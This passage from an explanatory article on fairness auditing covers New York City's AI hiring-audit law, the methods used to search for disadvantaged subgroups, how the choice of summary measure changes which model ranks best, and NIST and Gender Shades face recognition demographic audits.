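| Black or African American | 4,108 | 84.0% | 2,429 | 81.9% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 4,242 | 81.8% | 2,410 | 77.7% |
| Asian | 24,043 | 70.4% | 17,531 | 70.0% |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | no data | no data | no data | no data |
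| Native American or Alaska Native | no data | no data | no data | no data |

Five of the 14 combinations are missing. PwC states that it had no data for four of them. The fifth is women of two or more races, for whom the summary gives no count, selection rate or reason for the omission. The totals allow a rough estimate of their number and selection rate. The audit covers 3,955 people of two or more races, 2,520 of them men, which leaves up to 1,435 women, or about 1.7% of the applicants with a known race and sex. The tool selected about 86% of these women, for an impact ratio of about 0.99.

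The missing row therefore hides no disadvantage. But the standard error for a group of this size is about 0.9 points, so the row can't have been left out for lack of evidence, and a reader who didn't do the subtraction would not know how these women fared. A larger group is also missing, since at least 3,900 applicants whose sex is known are not listed under any race.

The group that fares worst can be large. Asian applicants have the lowest ratio in the audit, 0.81, and are by far the largest category.

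### How many employers follow the law

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent about 18 months looking for every audit published under the law. By November 2024 they had found 116, in 44 reports. These covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, although nearly all of those companies use software to track applicants. The rest may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they do any of these. An earlier study by Wright and colleagues used the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider can't tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

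In 53% of the 116 audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of those low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, so a law requiring audits only by sex would not have revealed any of them.

Auditors did not all calculate the impact ratio the same way. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Gerchick and colleagues attribute this mainly to disagreements about which groups can be the standard of comparison. Some auditors had no real applicants to work with and used test data, and at least one of them generated the scores with a random number function.

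Missing demographic data is a bigger problem than the 2% rule. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several they outnumbered the applicants who did. The city doesn't let auditors infer the missing values. Gerchick and colleagues instead calculated how far the missing people could move each result. If a tool selected $s$ of the $n$ known members of a group, and $x$ applicants have no recorded group, then the group's true selection rate lies between

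$$\frac{s}{n+x} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

The lower limit applies if all the missing people belong to the group and the tool rejected them, and the upper limit if it selected them. The city's first example has 250 people of unknown race or sex and 41 known Native American applicants, of whom the tool selected 18. The Native American selection rate could therefore be from 6% to 92%, and if the other groups' rates stayed the same, the impact ratio could be from 0.12 to 1.78. Across the real audits that disclosed the number of missing people, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, since the missing people are unlikely to belong to a single group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the missing people resembled the known applicants in race and sex, the figure fell to 28%.

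The city has done little to check any of this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the law's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings, which cover the first two years of enforcement. The city had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they reviewed the same companies. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law.

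The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints, and it can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day. But public evidence of tougher enforcement is hard to find. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote, and in August 2026 the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) picked the Comptroller's eight-month-old report as the New York development for employers to know about.

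### The number of possible groups

New York's list is short because it uses two attributes. For an attribute with $m$ values, an auditor can require one of the values or ignore the attribute, which gives $m+1$ options. With two sexes and seven races, there are 3 × 8 = 24 possible groups, counting the whole population as one. With ten yes-or-no attributes, there are $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. Matilla, Němeček and colleagues (2025) report in *humancompatible.detect* that the number can reach 5,772,124,799 on US census data.

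An auditor can't consider every possible set of people, because one of those sets is everyone the model got wrong, and any imperfect model has a 100% error rate on that set. Kearns and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a model learns chance patterns in its training data. A meaningful search has to limit which groups it considers. The three best-developed approaches do this in different ways, and each can miss people that another would find.

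### Finding a group by predicting the model's decisions

Kearns and colleagues limit the search to groups that a simple rule can pick out from protected attributes such as race, sex and age. Their auditing algorithm needs each person's protected attributes, the model's decision and, to audit error rates, the correct answer. It doesn't need the model's other inputs, so a company could keep those secret. The algorithm either reports that the model is fair, within a set tolerance, or returns a group that the model treats differently.

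The method works because auditing a model for unfairness is the same problem as learning to predict its decisions from protected attributes. In the example with 400 applicants, someone who knows nothing about the applicants will guess the tool's decisions correctly half the time. Knowing only their sex or only their race doesn't help. But the rule "selected if a Black man, otherwise rejected" is right for 240 of the 400, or 60%. When a tool selects half of all applicants, any group with an unusual selection rate gives a rule that does better than guessing, and any rule that does better than guessing reveals such a group.

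That equivalence matters because computer scientists had already shown the learning problem to be hard. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can quickly find a good rule on every possible dataset, even when the rules are as simple as "female and over 50 and not a veteran". Kearns and colleagues proved that the same holds for auditing. The difficulty comes from how the running time grows with the number of attributes, so a spreadsheet is still enough for New York's 24 groups.

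Despite the theory, ordinary methods such as logistic regression often learn useful rules on real data, and wherever they do, they also work for auditing. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search a dataset on communities and crime with 18 protected attributes. Anyone can check a group that such a search returns by computing the group's rate, but if the search returns nothing, there may be no unfair group or the method may have failed to find one.

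Even an exhaustive search that finds no violation also offers little protection to small groups, because the algorithm multiplies each group's deviation from the overall rate by the group's share of the population. With a tolerance of 0.01, a group with half the population can deviate by at most 2 percentage points, but a group with 1% can deviate by any amount.

### The worst-off 5%, whoever they are

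*Evaluating model performance under worst-case subpopulations*, by Li, Namkoong and Xia, defines groups by a minimum size instead of a list of rules. The auditor chooses a share $\alpha$ of the population, such as 5%, and estimates the highest average error in any subpopulation at least that large. The attributes can be continuous, such as age or income, so the auditor doesn't have to choose cutoffs between age groups.

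Let $Z$ stand for a person's attributes and $\mu(Z)$ for the expected error among people with those attributes. The worst subpopulation of share $\alpha$ consists of the people with the highest values of $\mu(Z)$, and its average error is

$$W_\alpha = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\mu(Z)-\eta,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

The best $\eta$ is the cutoff that separates the worst-off share $\alpha$ from everyone else. If group membership is the only attribute in the audit of Model P, and we treat the model's measured rates as exact, the worst subpopulation for $\alpha$ = 1% is group F, with a rate of 18%. For $\alpha$ = 2%, it is F plus half of E. The cutoff is then E's rate of 13%, and the formula gives 13 + (1/0.02) × 0.01 × (18 − 13) = 15.5%. For $\alpha$ = 5%, it is F, E and some of D, with an average rate of 12.4%. For $\alpha$ = 100%, it is everyone, and the rate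 is the overall average of 5.6%.

An auditor can't observe $\mu(Z)$, only whether the model was right about each person. Averaging the worst 5% of these outcomes doesn't work, because Model P made 561 errors on 10,000 people, so the worst 500 outcomes are all errors and the error rate would be 100%. Li and colleagues avoid this with a two-stage estimate. The auditor splits the data in half and uses one half to fit a model that predicts a person's error from their attributes. The auditor then uses that model to predict the error for everyone in the other half, and averages the highest 5% of the predictions. To use all the data, the auditor swaps the halves, repeats the process and averages the two results.

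An auditor can choose $\alpha$ based on a group they already care about. Li and colleagues wanted a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin to perform well for patients of every race aged 50 or over. The smallest of those groups made up 5% of the data, so they set $\alpha$ to 5%. An auditor can also start from the highest acceptable error and find the smallest share that meets it. If the limit for Model P were 13%, that share would be 4.25%. Any subpopulation at least that large, described by any combination of the measured attributes, would have an average error of 13% or less.

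This broad promise depends on the first stage. If the fitted model is too simple to capture the higher error rate among older women, it will underestimate their errors, and the worst-case figure will be too low. If it overfits noise, its highest predictions will tend to be too high. Li and colleagues prove bounds on the estimation error that grow in proportion to $1/\alpha$, so for the same data the bound for a 1% subpopulation is five times as wide as for a 5% one. The method also doesn't name the group behind the figure it returns. The people with the highest predicted errors may share no simple description, which may make it hard for a developer to decide what to fix.

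### Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy

Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, wanted an answer that people could read. They search only for groups with fixed values of one or more attributes, such as Black women over 65. To audit a hiring tool, the auditor divides the applicants into those it selected and those it rejected, then looks for the group whose share of the two sets differs most:

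$$\text{MSD} = \max_{S}\,\big|\Pr(S \mid \text{selected}) - \Pr(S \mid \text{rejected})\big|$$

In the example with 400 applicants, Black men are 35% of the people selected (70 of 200) and 15% of those rejected (30 of 200). This difference of 20 points is the maximum, and the other three combinations of race and gender have differences of the same size. The difference is zero for men, women, Black applicants or white applicants as a whole.

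Němeček and colleagues use mixed-integer optimization to find the maximum among billions of groups. Methods of this kind discard whole batches of combinations once it is clear that none can beat the best one so far. Unlike regression, they can prove that they have found the true maximum in the data. The researchers tested their method on census datasets with 3 to 14 protected attributes, ignored groups with fewer than ten people, and allowed ten minutes per run. Almost every run finished, except for 13 on three datasets with many attributes and many people. The theoretical result on hardness still holds, so some other datasets would take far longer. Matilla and colleagues have since released the method as free software. They note that Fairlearn can measure combinations of attributes but doesn't search for the most biased one.

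The amount of data required grows in proportion to the number of attributes, even though the number of groups grows exponentially. With $p$ yes-or-no attributes and at least $N$ people in each of the two sets, the true maximum exceeds the measured one by at most

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2p+\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

with probability at least $1-2\delta$. This is possible because the margin needed to cover many groups at once depends on the logarithm of their number, and the logarithm of $3^p$ is proportional to $p$. "In proportion" doesn't mean "few", however. With 14 attributes and 95% confidence, 10,000 people in each set give a margin of 16 points, and getting it down to 5 points takes about 104,000. The real error is often smaller than this guarantee, and in the census experiments the estimates settled down well before the full dataset was in use.

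A more serious limitation is that the measure doesn't necessarily identify the worst-off group. Suppose the auditor of Model P compares the people who received errors with those who didn't. Group F makes up 3.2% of the first set and 0.9% of the second, a difference of 2.3 points, which is the smallest of the six. Group A has the largest difference, 12.2 points, with 28.5% of the errors and 40.7% of the correct decisions. The search would return A, the group that fares best, because it is large and its error rate is below average. For any one classifier, this measure equals the size-weighted deviation of Kearns and colleagues divided by a constant, so both rank the groups in the same order.

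### Combining a list with a search

Of the three methods, only that of Li and colleagues estimates how poorly a model performs for the people who fare worst, but it doesn't produce a description of those people in words. The other two return a group that an auditor can describe and check, but they favor large groups with moderate deviations over small groups with severe ones. When there are few enough groups to list, an auditor can partly correct for this by computing the plain error rate of every group above a minimum size, and use a search only when there are too many to list.

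None of these methods can find a group whose defining attribute is missing from the data. New York's audits record race and sex, so searching their data won't reveal a tool that screens out applicants who are disabled, pregnant or over 60. For this reason, Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws cover disability, pregnancy and age. Collecting data on one more attribute may help these applicants more than improving the search algorithm.

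The auditor should fix the list of named groups in writing before searching for others. Any group the search finds should be tested on fresh data, because a group selected for its poor results tends to look worse than it is (the winner's curse).

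## Choosing the summary measure

Even when the groups are fixed, the choice of summary measure can determine which model looks best. Suppose the auditor of Model P tests two more classifiers, Model Q and Model R, on the same 10,000 people.

| Group | Share of people | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 4% | 6% | 18% |
| B | 36% | 5% | 6% | 18% |
| C | 12% | 8% | 8% | 18% |
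| D | 9% | 9% | 8% | 18% |
| E | 2% | 13% | 10% | 18% |
| F | 1% | 18% | 11% | 18% |

Q has higher error rates than P in the two largest groups and lower ones in the three smallest. R has the same error rate in every group as P has in group F. No sensible auditor would choose R, but it ranks first on several common measures.

In the formulas below, $e_k$ is the error rate in group $k$, $w_k$ is the group's share of the people, and $K$ is the number of groups. The calculations treat the measured rates as exact.

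### Means, the worst group and the gap

The weighted mean error, $\bar e = \sum_k w_k e_k$, is 5.61% for P, 6.55% for Q and 18% for R, so P makes 94 fewer errors than Q in the test. The unweighted mean, $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k e_k$, is lower for Q (8.2%) than for P (9.5%), because a percentage point of error in F counts as much as one in A, a group 40 times as large.

Splitting a group can change the unweighted mean even when nobody is treated differently. If the auditor splits A into men and women, both with an error rate of 4%, P's unweighted mean falls from 9.5% to 8.7%. The weighted mean stays the same, and *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) gives this as the reason for weighting groups by size.

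The worst-group value, $\max_k e_k$, is 11% for Q and 18% for both P and R, although R makes 1,239 more errors than P. The gap, $\max_k e_k - \min_k e_k$, is 14 points for P, 5 for Q and 0 for R. Ranking the models by gap therefore reverses their order under the weighted mean.

Like the worst-group value, the gap does not change when a middle group does worse, for example if C's error rate in P rises from 8% to 17%. Neither measure is adjusted for the fact that some groups are harder to predict than others. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), which tests training methods on patient data, treats this as a central difficulty in defining the worst case.

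### Ratios, and what happens near zero

Ghosh and colleagues divide the lowest group result by the highest:

$$\text{min-max ratio} = \frac{\min_k e_k}{\max_k e_k}$$

A ratio of 1 means all groups have the same rate. P has a ratio of 0.22, Q 0.55 and R 1. The lowest impact ratio in a New York hiring audit is the same calculation applied to selection rates.

Unlike the gap, the ratio depends on whether the auditor counts errors or correct decisions. P's accuracy runs from 82% in F to 96% in A, so the gap is 14 points on either count. The accuracy ratio is 0.85, but the error rates are 18% and 4%, a ratio of 0.22. An auditor who borrowed the four-fifths rule as a threshold would therefore pass P on accuracy and fail it on errors.

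The bar exam model is a more extreme case, with false negative rates ranging from 0.24% for Asian women to 6.5% for Black men, a ratio of about 0.037. If the auditor instead compares the shares of successful candidates whom the model correctly predicted would pass, the rates are 99.8% and 93.5%, and the ratio is 0.94. Among candidates who passed, the model wrongly predicted failure 27 times as often for Black men as for Asian women, but its predictions were correct only 6% less often. When the error causes the harm, the error ratio describes the burden better, but it is unstable when the lowest rate is close to zero.

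If A's error rate in P fell from 4% to 1%, the min-max ratio would drop from 0.22 to 0.06, even if no other group's rate changed. If A's rate fell to zero, the ratio would be zero regardless of the rates in the other five groups, and the inverse ratio, the worst rate divided by the best, would be undefined. Error rates of 0.1% and 0.5% also give the same ratio as rates of 10% and 50%, though few people would consider them equally serious.

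Differences have the opposite fault, because they make disparities in rare errors look negligible. Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, examined the error rates of 126 algorithms in eight demographic groups. A false match occurs when an algorithm mistakes two people for the same person, and a false non-match when it fails to recognise the same person in two photographs. In a sample of the data, false match rates ranged from 0.001% to about 0.05%, and false non-match rates from 1.29% to 6.54%. The highest false match rate was therefore about 50 times the lowest, compared with about 5 times for false non-matches, but the difference was only about 0.05 percentage points, compared with 5.25.

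One proposed fairness score subtracts a weighted sum of the two differences from 1. Howard and colleagues found that over 95% of its values lay between 0.9 and 1. False matches typically made up half of the sum only when the auditor gave them at least 99% of the weight.

A more stable ratio divides the worst rate by the geometric mean of all the rates, which is the $K$th root of their product. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a test of face verification, includes this version because a single group with a very low rate affects it less. If A's rate in P fell from 4% to 1%, the worst-to-best ratio would rise from 4.5 to 18, but the ratio of worst to geometric mean would rise only from 2.2 to 2.7. The ratio is still undefined if any group has no errors, because the geometric mean is then zero.

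### Deviation from the mean, with and without group size

An auditor can also compare each group with the overall result and report the largest deviation, $\max_k |e_k - \bar e|$. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) uses this version, which gives 12.4 points for P. Lum and colleagues list a version that uses the unweighted mean instead, which gives 8.5 points. The first figure is higher because A and B make up 76% of the people, so the weighted mean lies close to their rates and the deviation is roughly the gap between F's rate and theirs.

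Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's deviation by the group's size to get $w_k|e_k - \bar e|$. This weighting completely reorders the groups in P.

| Group | Deviation from 5.61% | Deviation × share |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1.61 points | 0.64 points |
| B | −0.61 | 0.22 |
| C | +2.39 | 0.29 |
| D | +3.39 | 0.31 |
| E | +7.39 | 0.15 |
| F | +12.39 | 0.12 |

Group A has the largest value because it is big and does better than average. Among the groups that do worse than average, D has the largest value, at 0.31 points, and F has the smallest, at 0.12, even though F's error rate is twice D's.

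The product is easier to understand as a count of excess errors. If D had the overall error rate, its 900 people would receive about 50 errors instead of 81, so D has about 31 excess errors. F has about 12. Dividing these counts by the 10,000 people tested gives 0.31 and 0.12 percentage points. A developer who can work on only one group and wants to remove as many errors as possible has good reason to look at D first.

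The measure is a poor headline figure because it protects small groups weakly. F's error rate would have to reach about 35% before F overtook D. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) also criticises this weakness. Weighting by size keeps a handful of people from dominating the result by chance, but an auditor can account for chance directly without adjusting the size of the disparity.

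### Variance and the Gini coefficient

According to *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025), many fairness metrics reduce to the largest distance between any two groups. The variance and the Gini coefficient use every group's result. With $m$ for the unweighted mean, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k (e_k - m)^2$$

The variance of the group results is 27.5 for P and 4.2 for Q, in squared percentage points. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to read, at 5.2 and 2.0 points. Lum and colleagues found no fairness paper or software that summarised group results by their variance, but they recommend it because a simple formula can remove the part that comes from sampling error.

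The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, is the average difference between two groups divided by twice the mean:

$$G = \frac{1}{2m}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |e_i - e_j|}{K(K-1)}$$

Two different groups in P are on average 6.33 points apart, and the mean is 9.5%, so $G$ is 6.33/(2 × 9.5), or 0.33. For Q it is 0.15. The coefficient is 0 when all groups have the same rate and 1 when a single group has all the errors. Howard and colleagues prefer it to ratios because it stays within these limits and still works when some group has no errors.

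Because the Gini coefficient divides by the mean, it can make a model look more equal when more groups have high error rates. Suppose one model has an error rate of 4% for five groups and 18% for a sixth, while another has 4% for one group and 18% for the other five. The gap and the variance are the same for both models, but the Gini coefficient is 0.37 for the first and 0.15 for the second.

The coefficient also depends on how the auditor defines the groups. Howard and colleagues give the example of three groups with 5, 5 and 10 errors, for which $G$ is 0.25. Merging the first two groups produces two groups with 10 errors each, and $G$ falls to 0. They advise auditors to state their groups and group sizes whenever they report $G$.

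Every measure of spread, from the gap to the Gini coefficient, ranks R first. Howard and colleagues point out that a face matcher that rejects every pair of photographs also treats all groups equally. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) shows that the Gini coefficient, like the gap, can get worse when some people gain and nobody loses. If R's developer cut group A's error rate from 18% to 4%, R would make 560 fewer errors and no new ones, but its Gini coefficient would rise from 0 to 0.15.

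### Power means

An auditor who wants the worst-off groups to count for more, without ignoring everyone else, can use a power mean:

$$M_p = \left(\sum_k w_k\, e_k^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$, this measure is the weighted mean. With $p = 2$, it is the priority-weighted figure, which is 6.1% for Model P. As $p$ grows without limit, it approaches the worst-group value.

Cousins derives this family from a few conditions. A rise in any group's error rate must raise the summary, and doubling every rate must double it. If all groups have the same rate, the summary must equal that rate. A group that two models treat identically must not affect which model scores better. Only the power means satisfy these conditions and two more technical ones. Requiring also that evening out errors between groups never raise the summary limits $p$ to 1 or more. The gap fails the first condition, since C's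 error rate in P can rise without changing the gap.

The conditions don't determine $p$, and P and Q show how much depends on it.

| $p$ | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.61% | 6.55% |
| 2 | 6.08% | 6.63% |
| 3 | 6.69% | 6.73% |
| 4 | 7.42% | 6.84% |
| 10 | 11.5% | 7.7% |

Q overtakes P when $p$ is just above 3. Even at $p = 10$, P's figure is far below its worst-group value of 18%, because F has only 1% of the weight. Cousins saw the effect of group size when training classifiers on US income data. As $p$ rose, most of the early improvement came in the Black group, which was 9.6% of the data. The Native American group, which had higher losses but was only 1% of the data, improved sharply only at larger $p$.

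Switching from errors to accuracies also changes the trade-off. Because higher accuracy is better, values of $p$ below 1 favour worse-off groups. An auditor who applied a power mean to the accuracies of P and Q would have to lower $p$ to about −20 before Q came out ahead. Accuracies of 82% and 96% are close in relative terms, so moderate values of $p$ barely distinguish them. Cousins proves that no simple rescaling of errors into accuracies preserves the trade-offs, except for the plain mean and the worst group. An auditor who cares about errors should therefore apply the power mean to errors.

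### The worst-off share of people

The exponent $p$ is hard to explain to a hospital board. A share of people is easier to explain, and the worst-case measure of Li and colleagues uses one. This measure moves from the worst-group value to the weighted mean as the share grows. For the worst-off 5%, it is 12.4% in P and 9.4% in Q. Q has the lower figure for shares below 46%, and P does for shares above that. The choice between P and Q therefore depends on whether the audit should protect the worst-off third of the population or everyone equally, which non-specialists can debate.

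If the auditor instead sets a maximum average error rate of 10%, the smallest share of the population that meets it is 14.5% for P and 3.5% for Q. R's average error rate exceeds 10% even across the whole population.

Some researchers count groups instead of people. One measure in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) averages the results of the worst quarter of groups. A quarter of P's six groups is 1.5. If the auditor rounds this up to two, the measure equals 15.5%, the average for groups E and F, which together contain 3% of the people.

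Monteiro Paes and colleagues apply the same idea to deviations from the mean. In P, the average deviation is 1.7 points over everyone, 9.1 over the 3% of people in E and F, and 12.4 over F alone. When there are many groups, testing an average over a fixed share takes far less data than testing the largest deviation. But the average deviation measures spread, so R still gets a perfect score of zero.

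Cousins (2024), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, analyses a plain mixture of the two extremes:

$$\gamma\,\bar e + (1-\gamma)\max_k e_k$$

The mixture equals the highest average error the model could have if the mix of users changed but every group kept at least a fraction $\gamma$ of its present share. This guarantee is weaker than one that holds for any mix of groups. If a company knows that no group's share of its customers will fall by more than half, $\gamma$ is 0.5, and average error can't exceed 11.8% for P or 8.8% for Q. P has the better guarantee only when $\gamma$ is above 0.88, meaning the mix of users hardly changes.

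### Matching the measure to the question

Howard and colleagues suggest plotting overall error against a measure of spread and discarding any model that another one beats on both. This reduced their 126 face recognition algorithms to nine. But the result depends on the second measure. If the auditor plots the weighted mean against the gap, R stays in because only R has a gap of zero. If the auditor uses the worst-group value instead of the gap, Q beats R on both measures, which leaves a choice between P and Q. A measure of spread is therefore safest as a third figure, reported alongside the weighted mean and the worst-group value.

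| The auditor's question | Measure | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often is the model wrong overall? | Weighted mean | 5.61% | 6.55% | 18% |
| How often is it wrong in the average group, whatever the group's size? | Unweighted mean | 9.5% | 8.2% | 18% |
| How badly does it serve the worst-off group? | Worst-group value | 18% | 11% | 18% |
| How badly does it serve the worst-off 5% of people? | Mean over the worst-off share | 12.4% | 9.4% | 18% |
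| How high could average error go if no group's share fell by more than half? | Equal mixture of weighted mean and worst-group value | 11.8% | 8.8% | 18% |
| What is the error rate if errors count for more in groups that already have many? | Power mean, $p = 4$ | 7.4% | 6.8% | 18% |
| How many points separate the best and worst groups? | Gap | 14 | 5 | 0 |
| How large is the best group's rate relative to the worst group's? | Min-max ratio | 0.22 | 0.55 | 1 |
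| How far is any group from the overall rate? | Largest deviation, in points | 12.4 | 4.45 | 0 |
| Which group has the most excess errors? | Deviation weighted by size | D | C | none |
| How uneven are the results across all groups? | Standard deviation, in points | 5.2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| How uneven are they relative to the average rate? | Gini coefficient | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0 |

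## Audits whose conclusion depended on the summary measure

Changing the summary measure can reverse the conclusion of an audit of a real system, as it did for the invented models P, Q and R. Face analysis provides good examples because several auditors have published error rates for each group as well as overall, so anyone can recalculate the summary measures.

### Gender Shades

In Gender Shades (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that classify a person's gender from a photograph. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and divided them into four groups by gender and skin tone.

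Gender Shades measured the error rates of three commercial gender classifiers. IBM's was wrong about 12.1% of people overall and Face++'s about 10.0%, so a buyer who compared only averages would have preferred Face++. For darker-skinned women, their error rates were nearly equal, at 34.7% and 34.5%. Microsoft's classifier had the lowest error rates on both measures, at 6.3% overall and 20.8% for darker-skinned women. But it made no errors on lighter-skinned men, so the ratio of its highest group error rate to its lowest is infinite, and a buyer who ranked the classifiers by that ratio would have placed Microsoft's last.

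Gender Shades tested gender classifiers, which assign a face to a category, but people often cite it as a study of face recognition, which determines whether two photographs show the same person. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, complained that the figure of nearly 35% had become famous as a finding about face recognition. That is a fair complaint about the press coverage, but it doesn't weaken the finding about gender classifiers. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the study also prompted the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to start measuring demographic differences in face recognition in 2019.

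### NIST gives every algorithm the same average

NIST runs an ongoing test of algorithms that developers submit. An algorithm gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and pairs that score at or above a chosen threshold count as matches. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but more misses (false non-matches).

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* divides people into 50 groups, using five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. It calculates false match rates from pairs of people in the same group, because two people of the same sex, age and origin are the most likely to be mistaken for each other. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that its overall false match rate is 0.003%, or about one in 33,000. Because this rate is the same for every algorithm, it can't help a buyer choose between them.

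The group rates are far from equal. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives some of them for an algorithm called innovatrics_011. It falsely matches about one pair in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35, one in 200 among Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and one in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. The last rate is more than 200 times the first and more than 450 times the overall rate. (These groups are single countries. The main table combines countries into regions, so its worst figure for the same algorithm may be lower.)

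Rates this small matter because police and border agencies often compare one photograph with a whole database. NIST gives a simplified example in which the database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the false match rate is one in 100,000 for women and one in 10 million for men. For someone who isn't in the database, the chance of at least one false match is roughly the false match rate times the number of people of the same sex in the database. That is 20% for a woman and 0.8% for a man, even though women are only a fifth of the database.

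NIST also tests database searches directly, with 858,098 search photographs of about 654,000 people. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who aren't in the database return someone else. One algorithm's rate for East Asian women is about 200 times as high, while another's is no more than three times as high for any group. Part of the first difference comes from the database, which contains over three times as many East Asian women as East European women, but both algorithms searched the same database.

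An advertised error rate may describe only the group that the tester used to set the threshold. In an example from *Summarizing Demographic Differentials* (Grother, 2022), men aged 30 to 45 had a false positive in 0.1% of searches. At the same threshold, the rate was 0.88% for women of that age and 3.05% for girls aged 13 to 15.

### Where NIST's own columns disagree

For each algorithm, NIST publishes the false match rates of the best and worst groups, along with five measures of how unequal the rates are across groups. Three are the ratios of the worst rate to the best rate, to the arithmetic mean and to the geometric mean. The fourth is the mean absolute log ratio, which measures how far a typical group's rate is from the geometric mean, in powers of ten. The fifth is the Gini coefficient.

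Two hypothetical algorithms show how these measures can disagree. Algorithm X has a false match rate of 1% in one group and 0.01% in the other 49. Algorithm Y has a rate of 1% in 25 groups and 0.01% in the other 25.

| Measure | Algorithm X | Algorithm Y | Less equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst rate | 1% | 1% | tie |
| Worst ÷ best | 100 | 100 | tie |
| Worst ÷ arithmetic mean | 34 | 2 | X |
| Worst ÷ geometric mean | 91 | 10 | X |
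| Mean absolute log ratio | 0.08 | 1.0 | Y |
| Gini coefficient | 0.66 | 0.50 | X |

Y gives 24 more groups the high error rate than X does and does better than X in none, but the Gini coefficient and the two ratios to a mean make Y look more equal. This happens because the mean rises as more groups get the worst rate. The mean absolute log ratio depends instead on how many groups are far from the middle, so it makes X look better.

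Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reported that the leading candidate in NIST's 2022 draft was the ratio of the worst group's rate to the geometric mean of the group rates, even though it is problematic when rates are near zero. An international standard published in 2024 now requires that ratio and the Gini coefficient. Both measures would rank Y above X, so a buyer should read them alongside the group rates.

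NIST's table of misses is not directly comparable with its table of false matches. The table of misses divides people only by region of birth, while the table of false matches uses finer groups. Dividing people more finely can only widen the spread, so this may explain some of the larger spread in false matches. NIST also uses a different threshold for misses, which gives an overall false match rate of 0.001%.

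### One report and two opposite headlines

Two organizations drew opposite conclusions from NIST's first report on demographic differences, published in 2019. The technology think tank ITIF concluded in *The Critics Were Wrong* that the most accurate algorithms showed no significant demographic bias. It cited 17 of the best algorithms for checking whether two photographs match, which missed at most 0.49% of true matches for Black women and 0.85% for white men. The campaign site Privacy SOS reported that most algorithms made 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Black women as for white men.

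Both sets of figures can be right, because they describe different errors by different algorithms. NIST found that false match rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates often varied by less than a factor of 3. ITIF's figures are good evidence about misses, which matter most to a traveler an airport gate fails to recognize. They don't rule out a large difference in false matches, which matter more to someone the police might wrongly suspect. Privacy SOS's figure covers false matches, the relevant error for police use, but it describes the majority of algorithms, not the ones a careful buyer would choose.

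infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019) quotes NIST's finding that, in database searches, the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. Buyers therefore don't always have to trade accuracy for equality, but the two measures can still rank the top algorithms differently. In a later round, Idemia said that its Idemia-009 algorithm had the most equal false match rates of the 100 most accurate algorithms, while Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* ranked it between fourth and ninth on accuracy, depending on the type of photograph.

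### Two fairness scores that were hard to interpret

A buyer comparing 126 algorithms will want one fairness score that covers both false matches and missed matches. Howard and colleagues examined two proposed scores, using the error rates that NIST published in 2019 for eight groups of people in US police booking photographs. Police officers had assigned the demographic labels.

The Fairness Discrepancy Rate, from the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, is 1 minus a weighted sum of two gaps between groups, one in false match rates and one in miss rates. The Inequity Rate, from NIST scientists, uses ratios instead. It divides the worst group's false match rate by the best group's and raises the result to the power $\alpha$, does the same for miss rates with the power $1-\alpha$, and multiplies the two. A larger $\alpha$ gives false matches more weight, and the auditor chooses its value.

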